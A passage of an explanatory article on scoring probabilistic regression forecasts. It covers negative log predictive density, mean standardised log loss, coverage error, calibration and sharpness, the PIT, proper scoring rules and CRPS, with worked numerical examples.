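# Scoring rules for probabilistic regression: negative log predictive density, mean standardised log loss and quantile coverage error

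## What does a regression model claim when it states its uncertainty?

In statistics and machine learning, regression means predicting a number, called the target, from other known quantities, called the inputs. For example, a model might predict tomorrow's noon temperature from today's pressure and wind, or the torque a robot arm needs from the position and speed of its joints. An ordinary regression model returns a single best guess, while a probabilistic one returns a probability distribution over all the values the target might take, so that a user can see how far off the guess may be. Such a forecast is harder to judge than a single guess because the forecast is a distribution and the outcome is one number. Negative log predictive density (NLPD), mean standardised log loss (MSLL) and quantile coverage error (QCE) are three measures for judging these forecasts. GPyTorch, a software library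 for one family of probabilistic regression models, includes functions for all three.

### Reading a forecast

A regression model might forecast tomorrow's noon temperature as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. This is a predictive distribution, the probability distribution a model outputs for one unknown target, given the input.

The density at a value is the probability per degree that the model states near that value. Here it is 0.199 at 20 degrees, 0.065 at 23 and 0.002 at 26. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow band gives the band's approximate probability, so the model gives about 6.5% to the one-degree band around 23. A density can exceed 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the peak would be about 4 per degree.

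A quantile maps a probability back to a value. The 90% quantile of this forecast is 22.6 degrees, so the model assigns a 90% probability to a temperature at or below 22.6. The 10% quantile is 17.4. Two quantiles bound an interval, which is central if the model assigns equal probability above and below it. The 95% central interval therefore runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. For a Gaussian, these lie 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives an interval of 16.1 to 23.9 degrees here. The 95% is the nominal level, the share of outcomes the interval is supposed to contain.

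A single day can hardly ever refute a forecast like this. A noon temperature of 26 or more had a stated chance of about 1 in 740, so observing one would cast doubt on the forecast but not contradict it. The forecast is a claim about frequencies, so testing it takes many forecasts and their outcomes.

### What the stated variance has to cover

A model can be uncertain about a measurement for two reasons. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, write the target as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the underlying function of the inputs and ε is noise, the scatter that remains even when the inputs are the same. The model is uncertain about f because it has seen only a limited number of examples, and ε would be unpredictable even if f were known exactly. Since the forecast is of the noisy y, its variance is the sum of the variances from these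 two sources.

Suppose that in the temperature forecast, uncertainty about f contributes a variance of 1 and noise contributes a variance of 3, for a total variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the forecast included only the uncertainty about f, its standard deviation would be 1 and its 95% interval would run from 18.0 to 22.0, which would contain only about 67% of the actual readings. This mistake is easy to make in software. In a GPyTorch tutorial, for example, the code has to pass the model's output through a separate noise component before it computes any measure. Without that step, the distribution would describe the underlying function rather than the noisy measurements in the test data.

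More data reduces the uncertainty about the function f but not the noise. Rasmussen and Williams use Gaussian processes, which are models that place a probability distribution over functions. Their uncertainty about f is small near the training examples and grows with distance from them. In the basic version, the noise variance is the same for every input.

A regression model must infer how much of the scatter in the data is noise, and it can get this badly wrong. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted models with different fixed length-scales. The length-scale is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. With a length-scale less than a third of the correct one, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005 because the curve followed nearly every wobble in the data. With a length-scale three times too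 long, it rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the real variation as noise. Both models add up their variances correctly but attribute the variation to the wrong sources.

Smaller errors of this kind occur even when the fitting goes well. The GPyTorch tutorial fits a model to 100 points from a sine curve with a true noise variance of 0.04, and after 50 training steps the model estimates that variance at 0.032. If the model had the curve exactly right and used that noise estimate, its 95% intervals would contain about 92% of new measurements.

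### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) say that events to which a method assigns probability p should happen with relative frequency p. If the temperature model is calibrated, about 95% of noon readings should fall inside its 95% intervals, about 10% should fall at or below its 10% quantiles, and so on for every level.

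Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that it is a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. One can therefore compute sharpness before observing any outcomes, and forecasts can be entirely wrong however sharp they are.

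A user needs more than calibration, as a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows. On each of 10,000 occasions, the computer draws a number μ, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and states that second distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.

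| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The climatological forecaster is calibrated by construction, and its extra 0.7 points at the 90% level are due to chance. But it gives the same forecast every day, so it can't help anyone decide whether to take a coat on a particular day. Its intervals are about 40% wider than they need to be. The forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, even states that a forecast of climatology has no sharpness.

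Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should state the sharpest distributions it can while remaining calibrated. This is a good working rule, but one of their constructions shows that it can fail if calibration is required only over all cases together. As a numerical version of that construction, suppose the correct standard deviation is 1 degree on half of all days and 0.25 degrees on the other half. A forecaster that states about 0.79 on the first kind of day and 0.40 on the second, with suitably shaped distributions, is perfectly calibrated over all days together, because its overconfidence on the first kind and its underconfidence on the second cancel at every quantile. Its average stated variance is 0.39, against a correct average of 0.53, so it is also sharper than the correct forecast.

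### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) makes it possible to check calibration at every level at once instead of one interval at a time. The PIT value of an outcome is the probability the model assigned to values at or below it. If a temperature forecast is Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, a reading of 23 has a PIT value of 0.93 and a reading of 17 has a PIT value of 0.07. PIT values always lie between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome's units or the forecast for that day.

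A calibrated model's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The PIT value is at or below 0.1 exactly when the outcome is at or below the model's 10% quantile, which for a calibrated model happens a tenth of the time. Likewise, the value is at or below 0.2 a fifth of the time, so another tenth of the values must lie between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, define probabilistic calibration as this uniformity, meaning that for every α between 0 and 1, the chance of a PIT value at or below α is α. They tested neural networks on 57 data sets and found that the networks did not meet this definition on many of them.

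The shape of a non-uniform histogram of PIT values also hints at what has gone wrong. When the predictive distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails and the histogram is typically U-shaped. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. Biased forecasts, which are consistently too high or too low, tilt the histogram into a roughly triangular shape. The histogram also shows coverage, since the share of outcomes inside the central 90% intervals is the share of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95.

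A flat histogram does not show that each individual forecast is right. The climatological forecaster produces one. Gneiting and colleagues give another example, borrowed from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which every forecast has either the wrong mean or the wrong spread, but the histogram is nearly flat because the errors offset each other over the whole run. Calibration within groups of similar cases is a stricter requirement, and it cannot be checked with a single pooled histogram.

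### Two senses of an honest forecast

People call a forecast honest either when it states what the forecaster believes or when events it gives a 95% probability happen about 95% of the time. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) calls the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement "consistency", and the match between forecasts and observations "quality". Calibration is one aspect of quality. A sincere forecaster with poor judgement is consistent but miscalibrated. A forecaster who knows a storm is coming but still states the long-run average chance of one may be calibrated, but is not consistent.

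Nobody can inspect a forecaster's private judgement, so the usual way to encourage consistency is to choose a penalty that misreporting cannot be expected to reduce. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the penalty is the squared difference instead, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 100% still gives 0.30, and no other statement gives less than 0.21.

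Glenn Brier introduced the squared penalty in 1950, when he was looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). John McCarthy stated the general condition for such a score in 1956. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution Q minimises their expected penalty by stating Q, and strictly proper if stating any other distribution P gives a higher expected penalty.

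The definition of a proper scoring rule also applies to regression, even though a fitted model has no private belief to misreport. If the correct distribution takes the place of the forecaster's belief, the definition means that no wrong model can have a better expected score than the correct one. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Scoring probabilistic forecasts*, argue similarly that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way, whether or not anyone wants to influence a forecaster's behaviour.

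Measures of calibration can penalise a forecaster for stating the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, describe a case with yes/no outcomes whose true probabilities vary between one third and two thirds. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups the cases that received the same stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets an error that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. One who states each true probability gets an error of at least one third however many cases there are, because no two forecasts coincide and each group therefore holds a single case, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. Hartline and colleagues show that, for all calibration measures known before theirs, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases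 the measured error. The paper then constructs a measure that does favour the truth, so the fault lies in how people have measured calibration on finite samples.

Interval coverage in regression is a milder case, since it pools all the outcomes into one group. In the simulated weather, the ideal and climatological forecasters' 90% intervals each have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Coverage therefore gives a forecaster no incentive either to report its true beliefs or to misreport them. A strictly proper score does distinguish the two forecasters. One such score, the negative logarithm of the predictive density at the outcome, averaged 1.41 for the ideal forecaster and 1.75 for the climatological one (lower is better).

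That last score is NLPD, the negative log of the density the model gave to the observed value, averaged over the test points. It is strictly proper and so addresses the first sense of honesty, though miscalibration also raises it. MSLL subtracts from NLPD the average log loss of a trivial model that predicts the same Gaussian for every input, with the mean and variance of the training targets. The subtracted amount does not depend on the model under test, so MSLL encourages honesty in the same sense. QCE is the absolute difference between the share of outcomes inside the stated central intervals and the nominal level, which is 95% by default in GPyTorch. It addresses only the second sense of honesty, and only at the chosen level.

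## How does negative log predictive density reward and punish a prediction?

If a model states density qᵢ for test case i and the outcome is yᵢ, then over n cases

NLPD = −(1/n) × [log q₁(y₁) + log q₂(y₂) + … + log qₙ(yₙ)].

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. Rasmussen and Williams, in *Regression*, include the minus sign so that the result is a loss rather than a utility. Waghmare and Ziegel note that some authors minimise proper scores and others maximise them. A reported "test log-likelihood" is usually NLPD with the sign reversed.

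Raising e to the power −NLPD gives the geometric mean of the densities a model assigned to the observed outcomes. If one model's NLPD is 0.1 lower than another's, its geometric mean density is about 10.5% higher.

### Width and surprise

A Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ has density exp(−(y−μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²) at y. Taking the logarithm turns the quotient into a difference and removes the exponential, which leaves

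−log q(y) = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y−μ)²/(2σ²).

The term ½ log(2πσ²) is a charge for width. It depends only on the forecast, and every doubling of σ adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The term (y−μ)²/(2σ²) is a charge for surprise, equal to half the squared z-score, where the z-score is the prediction error divided by the stated standard deviation. A wider forecast costs more in width and less in surprise. Here is the loss for three versions of the temperature forecast, all with a mean of 20 °C:

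| Noon temperature | Loss if σ = 1 | Loss if σ = 2 | Loss if σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.92 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| 23 °C | 5.42 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| 26 °C | 18.92 | 6.11 | 3.43 |

For any single day, the σ that gives the lowest NLPD is the size of that day's error, which nobody knows in advance. If a model predicts the same σ for every case, its NLPD is lowest when σ² equals its mean squared error, and the surprise term then averages exactly ½. If the surprise term averages well above ½, the model's predicted standard deviations are too small for its errors, whether those errors come from noise or from a poorly predicted mean.

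### Why the correct distribution wins on average

Suppose the outcomes come from a density p and the model states q. The expected loss from stating q, minus the expected loss from stating p, is

∫ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)] dy.

This integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, and it can't be negative. The proof needs only the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t and is an equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/p gives

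∫ p log(q/p) dy ≤ ∫ p (q/p − 1) dy ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

and reversing the sign gives the result. Equality requires q and p to agree everywhere that matters, so the log score is strictly proper. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the equivalent argument for a finite list of outcomes. It adds an economic reading: a sponsor who pays forecasters b times the log of their stated probability is in effect buying information at a price of b per unit.

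Even the correct forecast has a positive expected loss in most units. For a Gaussian, this loss is ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½, or about 1.42 + ln σ. The temperature forecast with σ = 2 would have an average loss of 2.11 if its distribution were correct. An NLPD of 2.11 is therefore hard to judge without knowing how noisy the target is, and only differences between models on the same test cases are easy to interpret. In the simulated weather described earlier, the climatological forecaster's expected loss is ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, higher than the ideal forecaster's, and the simulation gave a difference of 0.34.

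A difference in log loss can be read as the rate at which a bettor's money grows. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) links the log score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence to a theory of gambling that J. L. Kelly published in 1956. Suppose a bookmaker divides the temperature scale into narrow bands and sets payouts that would be fair if q were correct. A bettor who believes p spreads all their money across the bands in proportion to p, and ends up with p(y)/q(y) times the original stake. The logarithm of their wealth therefore grows on each bet by q's log loss minus p's. An average advantage of 0.1 nats means average growth of 10.5% per bet, which would multiply the money by about 22,000 over 100 bets.

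### The price of a wrong standard deviation

For Gaussians the divergence has a simple form. Let the model have the correct mean but state a standard deviation of k times the correct one. Its width term is ln k higher than it should be. Its expected surprise term is 1/(2k²), where the correct forecast's is ½. The expected cost of the mistake is therefore

ln k + 1/(2k²) − ½.

| Scale factor k | Change in width term | Change in surprise term | Total cost (nats) |
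|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.3863 | +7.5000 | 6.1137 |
| 0.5 | −0.6931 | +1.5000 | 0.8069 |
| 0.9 | −0.1054 | +0.1173 | 0.0119 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | +0.0953 | −0.0868 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | +0.6931 | −0.3750 | 0.3181 |
| 4 | +1.3863 | −0.4688 | 0.9175 |

Negative log predictive density penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Halving the correct standard deviation adds an average of 0.81 nats per case, while doubling it adds 0.32. The difference grows with the size of the error because the surprise term rises with 1/k² and the width term only with the logarithm of k, where k is the ratio of the stated standard deviation to the correct one. A forecast ten times too narrow adds about 47 nats per case, and one ten times too wide adds 1.8. The temperature model that left out the noise, and so stated a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, would incur the 0.81-nat penalty.

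The curve is very flat near k = 1, where the penalty is approximately (k − 1)². A 10% error in every standard deviation adds about 0.01 nats, and a 1% error adds about 0.0001. Two models whose NLPDs differ only in the second decimal place may therefore have noticeably different prediction intervals.

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) proves results for exponential families, a broad class of distributions. Log loss typically penalises an overestimate of scale less than an underestimate by the same factor. The paper's experiments on Covid-19 mortality, temperature and retail forecasts showed the predicted effects. The paper also shows that hedging can help under some proper losses when the distribution shifts between forecasting and testing.

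A forecaster who is unsure of the noise level should therefore err on the wide side. If the correct standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the forecaster must state a single Gaussian, expected loss is lowest at a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, rather than at the average of 2. This is consistent with the score being proper, since 5 is the variance of the outcomes given what the forecaster knows.

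An error in the mean increases the surprise term. If the stated mean is off by b correct standard deviations and the stated standard deviation is k times the correct one, the total penalty is ln k + (1 + b²)/(2k²) − ½. With b = 1 and the correct σ, the penalty is 0.5 nats, but stating a standard deviation √2 times larger reduces it to 0.35. A suitably larger stated uncertainty thus partly offsets the penalty for a biased mean, and a single NLPD value cannot show whether the mean or the spread was wrong.

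### Negative values and units

Unlike squared error, NLPD can be negative. This happens when the densities at the outcomes are mostly above 1, because the negative logarithm of such a density is below zero. A correct Gaussian forecast has a negative expected NLPD when its standard deviation σ is below 0.242.

Whether σ is below 0.242 depends on the unit of measurement. A standard deviation of 0.1 metres is 100 millimetres, and the forecast's density per millimetre is a thousandth of its density per metre. Changing from metres to millimetres therefore adds ln 1000, about 6.9 nats, to every model's score on every case. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds ln 1.8, about 0.59 nats. The difference between two models' scores stays the same as long as both use the same unit.

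*Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports results on nine standard data sets. Its main method has an NLPD of 2.95 on a data set about the strength of concrete and −6.51 on one about naval propulsion. A correct Gaussian would need a standard deviation of about 4.6 to average 2.95 and about 0.0004 to average −6.51. Because the two targets have such different scales, averaging NLPD across data sets is meaningless without some correction, such as subtracting a baseline model's loss, as MSLL does.

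Transformations other than simple rescaling need more care. For example, a model of house prices may predict the logarithm of the price. Comparing it with a model of the price itself requires converting its density to the price scale, which adds the average log price to its NLPD. If prices are around 300,000, this adds about 12.6 nats, and leaving it out unfairly favours the log model. Many programs also divide the targets by their standard deviation before training. Scores on that scale are lower than in the original units if the standard deviation is above 1, and higher if it is below 1.

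### Ensembles and samples

Many forecasts are not a single Gaussian. A common approach is to train several networks, each predicting a Gaussian, and use an equally weighted mixture of their predictions. The mixture's density is the average of its members' densities, so its loss is minus the log of that average. The densities can be too small for a computer to represent, so Kelen and colleagues work with logarithms throughout. They add the log of each component's weight to its log density, then combine the results with a numerically stable routine for the log of a sum of exponentials.

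Some programs instead replace the mixture with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Suppose two members differ on whether a cold front will arrive by noon, so one predicts 17 °C and the other 23 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The mixture has two peaks. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 20 °C and a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, so its density is highest at 20 °C, where both members' densities are low.

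| Noon temperature | Loss of the mixture | Loss of the fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | 1.61 | 2.52 |
| 20 °C | 5.42 | 2.07 |

If the mixture is correct, the fitted Gaussian's loss is about 0.46 nats per case higher than the mixture's on average. If the front tends to arrive halfway through the morning and leave the temperature near 20 °C, the fitted Gaussian has the lower loss. Averaging the members' separate losses gives 9.92 when the temperature is 23 °C, because the member that predicted 17 °C has a very large loss. The mixture's loss can never exceed this average. A paper that reports the NLPD of an ensemble should state which of these three calculations it uses.

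Up to constants, the fitted version is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, (y−μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the forecast-evaluation library scoringrules, explains that this score is proper for any forecast with a finite mean and variance but ignores everything else about the forecast's shape. Two forecasts with the same mean and variance get the same score even if one has two peaks and the other has one.

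Negative log predictive density is harder to compute when a forecast is a set of samples, because a list of values has no density. Weather centres produce such forecasts by running a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions, and some neural networks output random draws. According to scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, the log score generally requires extra assumptions about the distribution between and beyond the samples. One option is to centre a small Gaussian bump, called a kernel, on each sample and average the bumps. The loss then depends on the width of the bumps. For samples at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C and an outcome of 23 °C, the loss is 3.83 if the bumps have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and 2.81 if they have a standard deviation of 1 °C.

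Kelen and colleagues faced this problem because their networks generate samples and the earlier work reported log loss. They used a method that adapts the width of each bump to a rough first estimate of the density around it. They note that no unbiased estimator of a density from samples can exist. Any NLPD for a model that outputs samples therefore partly measures the quality of the density estimator.

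### Where the log score came from, and why it is unusual

Gneiting calls the log score the "ignorance score" in a set of slides and credits it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and to Roulston and Smith in 2002.

*ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark of regression models for tabular data, points out that there are infinitely many proper scoring rules, so propriety alone is no reason to choose negative log predictive density. Bernardo (1979) gave a reason to choose it in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, which concerns the design of experiments. In principle, a scientist should choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. Bernardo showed that choosing the experiment with the highest expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a reasonable constraint on the utility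 function.

A score is local if it depends on the stated distribution only through its density at the outcome. Bernardo's theorem is that any smooth, strictly proper, local score must have the form A log q(y) + B(y), where A is a constant and B does not depend on the forecast. To sketch the proof, suppose the score is s(q(y)) and the forecaster believes p. They choose q to maximise the expected score ∫ p(y) s(q(y)) dy, subject to q integrating to 1. At the maximum, p(y) s′(q(y)) must equal the same constant A for every y. Propriety requires the maximum to be at q = p, so p s′(p) = A, and therefore s(p) is A log p plus a constant.

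This argument is only as convincing as the reasons for wanting locality. The web essay *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, which shares its title with Bernardo's paper, calls locality reasonable but harder to motivate than propriety. The uniqueness result also depends on a strict definition of locality, in which the score uses only the density's value at the outcome. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, let the score use the density's derivatives at the outcome as well. They found many more proper rules when the highest derivative is of even order, and none when it is odd.

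Machine learning researchers then disagreed about the log score. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quinonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes a competition run under PASCAL, a European research network, to test whether learning algorithms could give good probabilistic predictions as well as good point predictions. The organisers judged entries on several regression and classification tasks, using traditional losses for the point predictions and other losses for the stated uncertainty. For regression, they used NLPD to score the stated uncertainty.

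The team that won the competition's Outaouais regression task criticised the scoring in its write-up. It accepted that a score should be proper but argued that a proper score does not guarantee that the best method for a practical task will win. It objected particularly to local scores such as NLPD and recommended a score that takes account of distance.

One objection to negative log predictive density is that it ignores how close the rest of a forecast's probability is to the outcome. For example, two forecasts both give a 1% chance, spread evenly, to temperatures between 24.5 and 25.5 °C. One puts the other 99% very close to 24 °C, and the other puts it very close to −10 °C. If the temperature turns out to be 25 °C, both have a loss of 4.61 nats because both had a density of 0.01 there, even though the first put most of its probability much closer to the actual temperature.

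### A single large error

If a Gaussian model is correct for 999 of 1,000 test points but is off by 20 predicted standard deviations on the last, that point's surprise term is 20²/2 = 200, which alone adds 0.2 to the mean. Predicting every standard deviation about a third too small would raise the mean by about as much. Whether this model scores better than another may therefore depend on one record, which could be the result of a typing error or a broken sensor.

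The penalty for a large error depends on the tails of the predictive distribution. A Gaussian gives an error of 20 standard deviations or more a probability of about 5 in 10⁸⁹. A much heavier-tailed Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale would have given a loss of only 12.5 nats on the same point, adding about 0.01 to the mean.

The score can become infinite. In one of Kelen and colleagues' tests, on a protein data set of 45,730 cases, a network from earlier work had an infinite loss under one of its settings. Its point predictions under that setting were unremarkable, with a root mean squared error of 4.70, compared with 3.96 and 5.75 under the other two. Kelen and colleagues explain that when an outcome falls too far outside the predicted distribution, its computed density rounds to zero. For a Gaussian, the formula above avoids this problem because it never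 computes the density itself. A program that computes the density first and then takes its logarithm will fail in single precision when the outcome is about 14 standard deviations from the predicted mean.

Capping the loss at, say, 10 nats per case makes the score improper. Every density below e⁻¹⁰ then receives the same loss, so a forecaster can lower their expected loss by moving probability out of the far tails and into the centre. It is better to publish the uncapped mean with the few largest contributions to it, so that readers can see how much the mean depends on them.

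### A narrow spike

The log score can also reward a prediction far too much. Suppose a sensor reads exactly 0 in 5% of cases, and its other readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A modeller who notices this predicts a mixture of the ordinary Gaussian, with 95% of the probability, and a very narrow Gaussian centred on 0, with the other 5%. For the ordinary readings, the mixture's negative log density is about 0.05 nats higher than that of the ordinary Gaussian alone. For the readings of exactly 0, the mixture's density grows without limit as the spike narrows, so the average negative log density falls without limit.

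| Standard deviation of the spike | NLPD |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.25 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.21 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | −0.71 |

Each tenfold narrowing of the spike lowers the mean by another 0.115 nats, without limit. It is useful to know that 5% of readings are exactly 0, but a user learns nothing more when the spike's width shrinks from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁰. With a narrow enough spike, the model would get the best score even if its forecasts for the other 95% were poor.

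This has happened on the wine data set, a standard benchmark. It has 1,599 cases, but its target is a quality grade with only six distinct values, the most common of which accounts for 42.59% of the cases. Kelen and colleagues tested two networks that output Gaussian mixtures, which scored −3.48 and −5.11, while five other methods scored between 0.80 and 0.97. The mixture networks had put increasingly narrow components on the six grades. Their root mean squared errors were both 0.66, no better than the others' 0.63 to 0.66. Kelen and colleagues add that a model could drive its score towards minus infinity while giving all the grades equal probability. Six equally weighted spikes of standard deviation 0.001, one on each grade, would score about −4.2. That is about 5 nats better than the best of the five other methods, even though the prediction would be the same for every wine.

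This does not contradict the proof of propriety, which assumed that the outcomes have a density, because a value that recurs exactly does not have one. Nearly all recorded data are rounded to some degree, so the size of the problem depends on how coarse the rounding is compared with the forecasts. If the rounding is known, the problem can be solved by taking the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the whole rounding interval, for example from 5.5 to 6.5 for a grade of 6. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this loss cannot fall below zero.

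### Scoring the whole cumulative distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was the alternative that the Outaouais winners recommended. Let F(z) be the probability that the model gives to values at or below z. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. For each threshold z, the model has in effect stated a probability for the yes/no event "the outcome will be at most z". The integrand is Brier's squared penalty for that statement, and the integral adds up the penalties over all thresholds. Lower is better.

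The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. If the forecast has cumulative distribution F and the outcomes have cumulative distribution G, the expected penalty at z is (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)). The forecaster controls only the squared term, which is zero at every z only when F = G.

An equivalent formula is CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. CRPS is therefore in the units of the target, and it reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. The formula also works directly on samples, without the need to choose a kernel. The five members from 18 to 22 °C lie on average 3 degrees from the outcome of 23, and the average distance between two members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is 1.6, so the CRPS is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 degrees. If the members are a random sample and the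 aim is to judge the distribution they came from, the "fair" version described by scoringrules leaves out the zero distances and gives 2.0.

CRPS addresses all three complaints. The forecasts that put 99% of their probability near 24 and near −10 score about 1 degree and 34 degrees respectively. The error of 20 standard deviations adds about 19.4 standard deviations to the total CRPS, compared with 200 nats under negative log predictive density, and raises the mean CRPS over 1,000 points by about 3%. On the sensor data, narrowing the spike from 10⁻³ to 10⁻²⁰ changes the CRPS by less than a thousandth of a unit.

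The problem with the spike comes from scoring densities, which have no upper limit, rather than from locality. The quadratic score, −q(y) + ½ ∫ q(z)² dz, is proper but not local, since it depends on the density everywhere. On the sensor data it also falls towards minus infinity as the spike narrows, and faster than the log score does. CRPS avoids the problem because it uses only cumulative probabilities.

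### Reasons to keep the log score

CRPS is insensitive to extreme errors, which is a weakness when the extremes matter. Suppose 99% of outcomes follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the other 1%, which could be floods or market crashes, follow a similar Gaussian centred ten standard deviations higher. The NLPD of a model that ignores the 1% is 0.44 nats per case worse than that of the correct forecast. Its CRPS is worse by only about 0.001 of a standard deviation, less than 0.2% of the total, because CRPS squares the gap between cumulative probabilities, so a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.0001. An insurer who chose between these models by CRPS would need an enormous test set to identify the dangerous one. The steep penalty that lets one faulty record dominate NLPD also makes it easier to detect a model that leaves out floods.

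CRPS also penalises a forecast that is too wide more than one that is too narrow by the same factor, whereas log loss does the reverse. If the correct standard deviation is σ, halving it adds 0.046σ to the expected CRPS and doubling it adds 0.092σ. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* proves that CRPS has this asymmetry for scale families in general. This is a reason to prefer log loss when overconfidence is a greater concern than vagueness.

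These costs in CRPS are proportional to σ, which matters when the noise varies between cases. Suppose a model doubles the correct standard deviation at a quiet site, where it is 1 degree, and at a turbulent one, where it is 10. In log loss it pays 0.32 nats at each. In CRPS it pays 0.09 degrees at the quiet site and 0.92 at the turbulent one, so the turbulent site largely decides the average. That is right if each degree of error costs the user the same amount, and wrong if the user cares about every site equally. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) treats equal sensitivity across scales, which it calls local scale invariance, and robustness to outliers as important properties when people choose models by average score. It proposes a scaled CRPS which, written as a loss, is

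E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

Like the Gaussian log loss, this score adds the logarithm of the stated width to an error measured relative to that width. It can still be computed from samples. But when a model can predict some values exactly, the logarithm rewards ever narrower forecasts, a fault the score shares with NLPD.

Finally, log losses have a meaningful sum, unlike other scores. If a model forecasts each outcome in a sequence given the earlier ones, its total log loss is the negative log of the density it gave to the whole sequence. The difference between two models' totals is therefore the log of the Bayes factor, the ratio by which the data should shift the odds between them. A lead of 0.05 nats per case over 100 such forecasts gives a Bayes factor of about 150. This also answers the complaint about −10 °C if the aim is to judge which model is more likely to be true.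 The two forecasts gave the same density to what happened, so the observation is no evidence for one over the other. For someone deciding what to wear, however, distance from the outcome matters.

The ranking of competing forecasters generally depends on the scoring rule, as scoringrules notes. The case for NLPD is strong when the target is truly continuous and measured with a reliable instrument. Before relying on it, an analyst should count how often the most common target value occurs and look at the largest individual losses. Each check takes a few lines of code, and the first would have revealed the repeated target values in the wine data.

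## What does standardising the log loss against a baseline add?

An NLPD of 2.11 is a good result if noon temperatures vary over the year with a standard deviation of 8 °C. If they vary with a standard deviation of 2 °C, it is no better than quoting the long-run average and spread every day. MSLL builds this comparison into the score. Rasmussen and Williams define it in *Regression* as the average, over the test cases, of the model's log loss minus that of the trivial model, a Gaussian with the training targets' mean m and variance s²:

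MSLL = (1/n) × Σ { −log qᵢ(yᵢ) − [½ log(2πs²) + (yᵢ − m)²/(2s²)] }.

A model that predicts about as well as the trivial one scores about zero, and better models have negative scores. If a model's score is positive, the user would do better to discard it and use the training mean and standard deviation instead.

Suppose the yearly standard deviation is 8 °C and the temperature model's standard deviation of 2 °C is correct. The model's expected loss is 2.11 and the trivial model's is 3.50, so the expected MSLL is −1.39. In Fahrenheit the two losses are 2.70 and 4.09, and the difference is still −1.39, because changing the unit adds the same amount to both.

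Raising e to the power −MSLL gives the ratio between the model's geometric mean density and the trivial model's. Here the ratio is 4.

### The ranking stays the same

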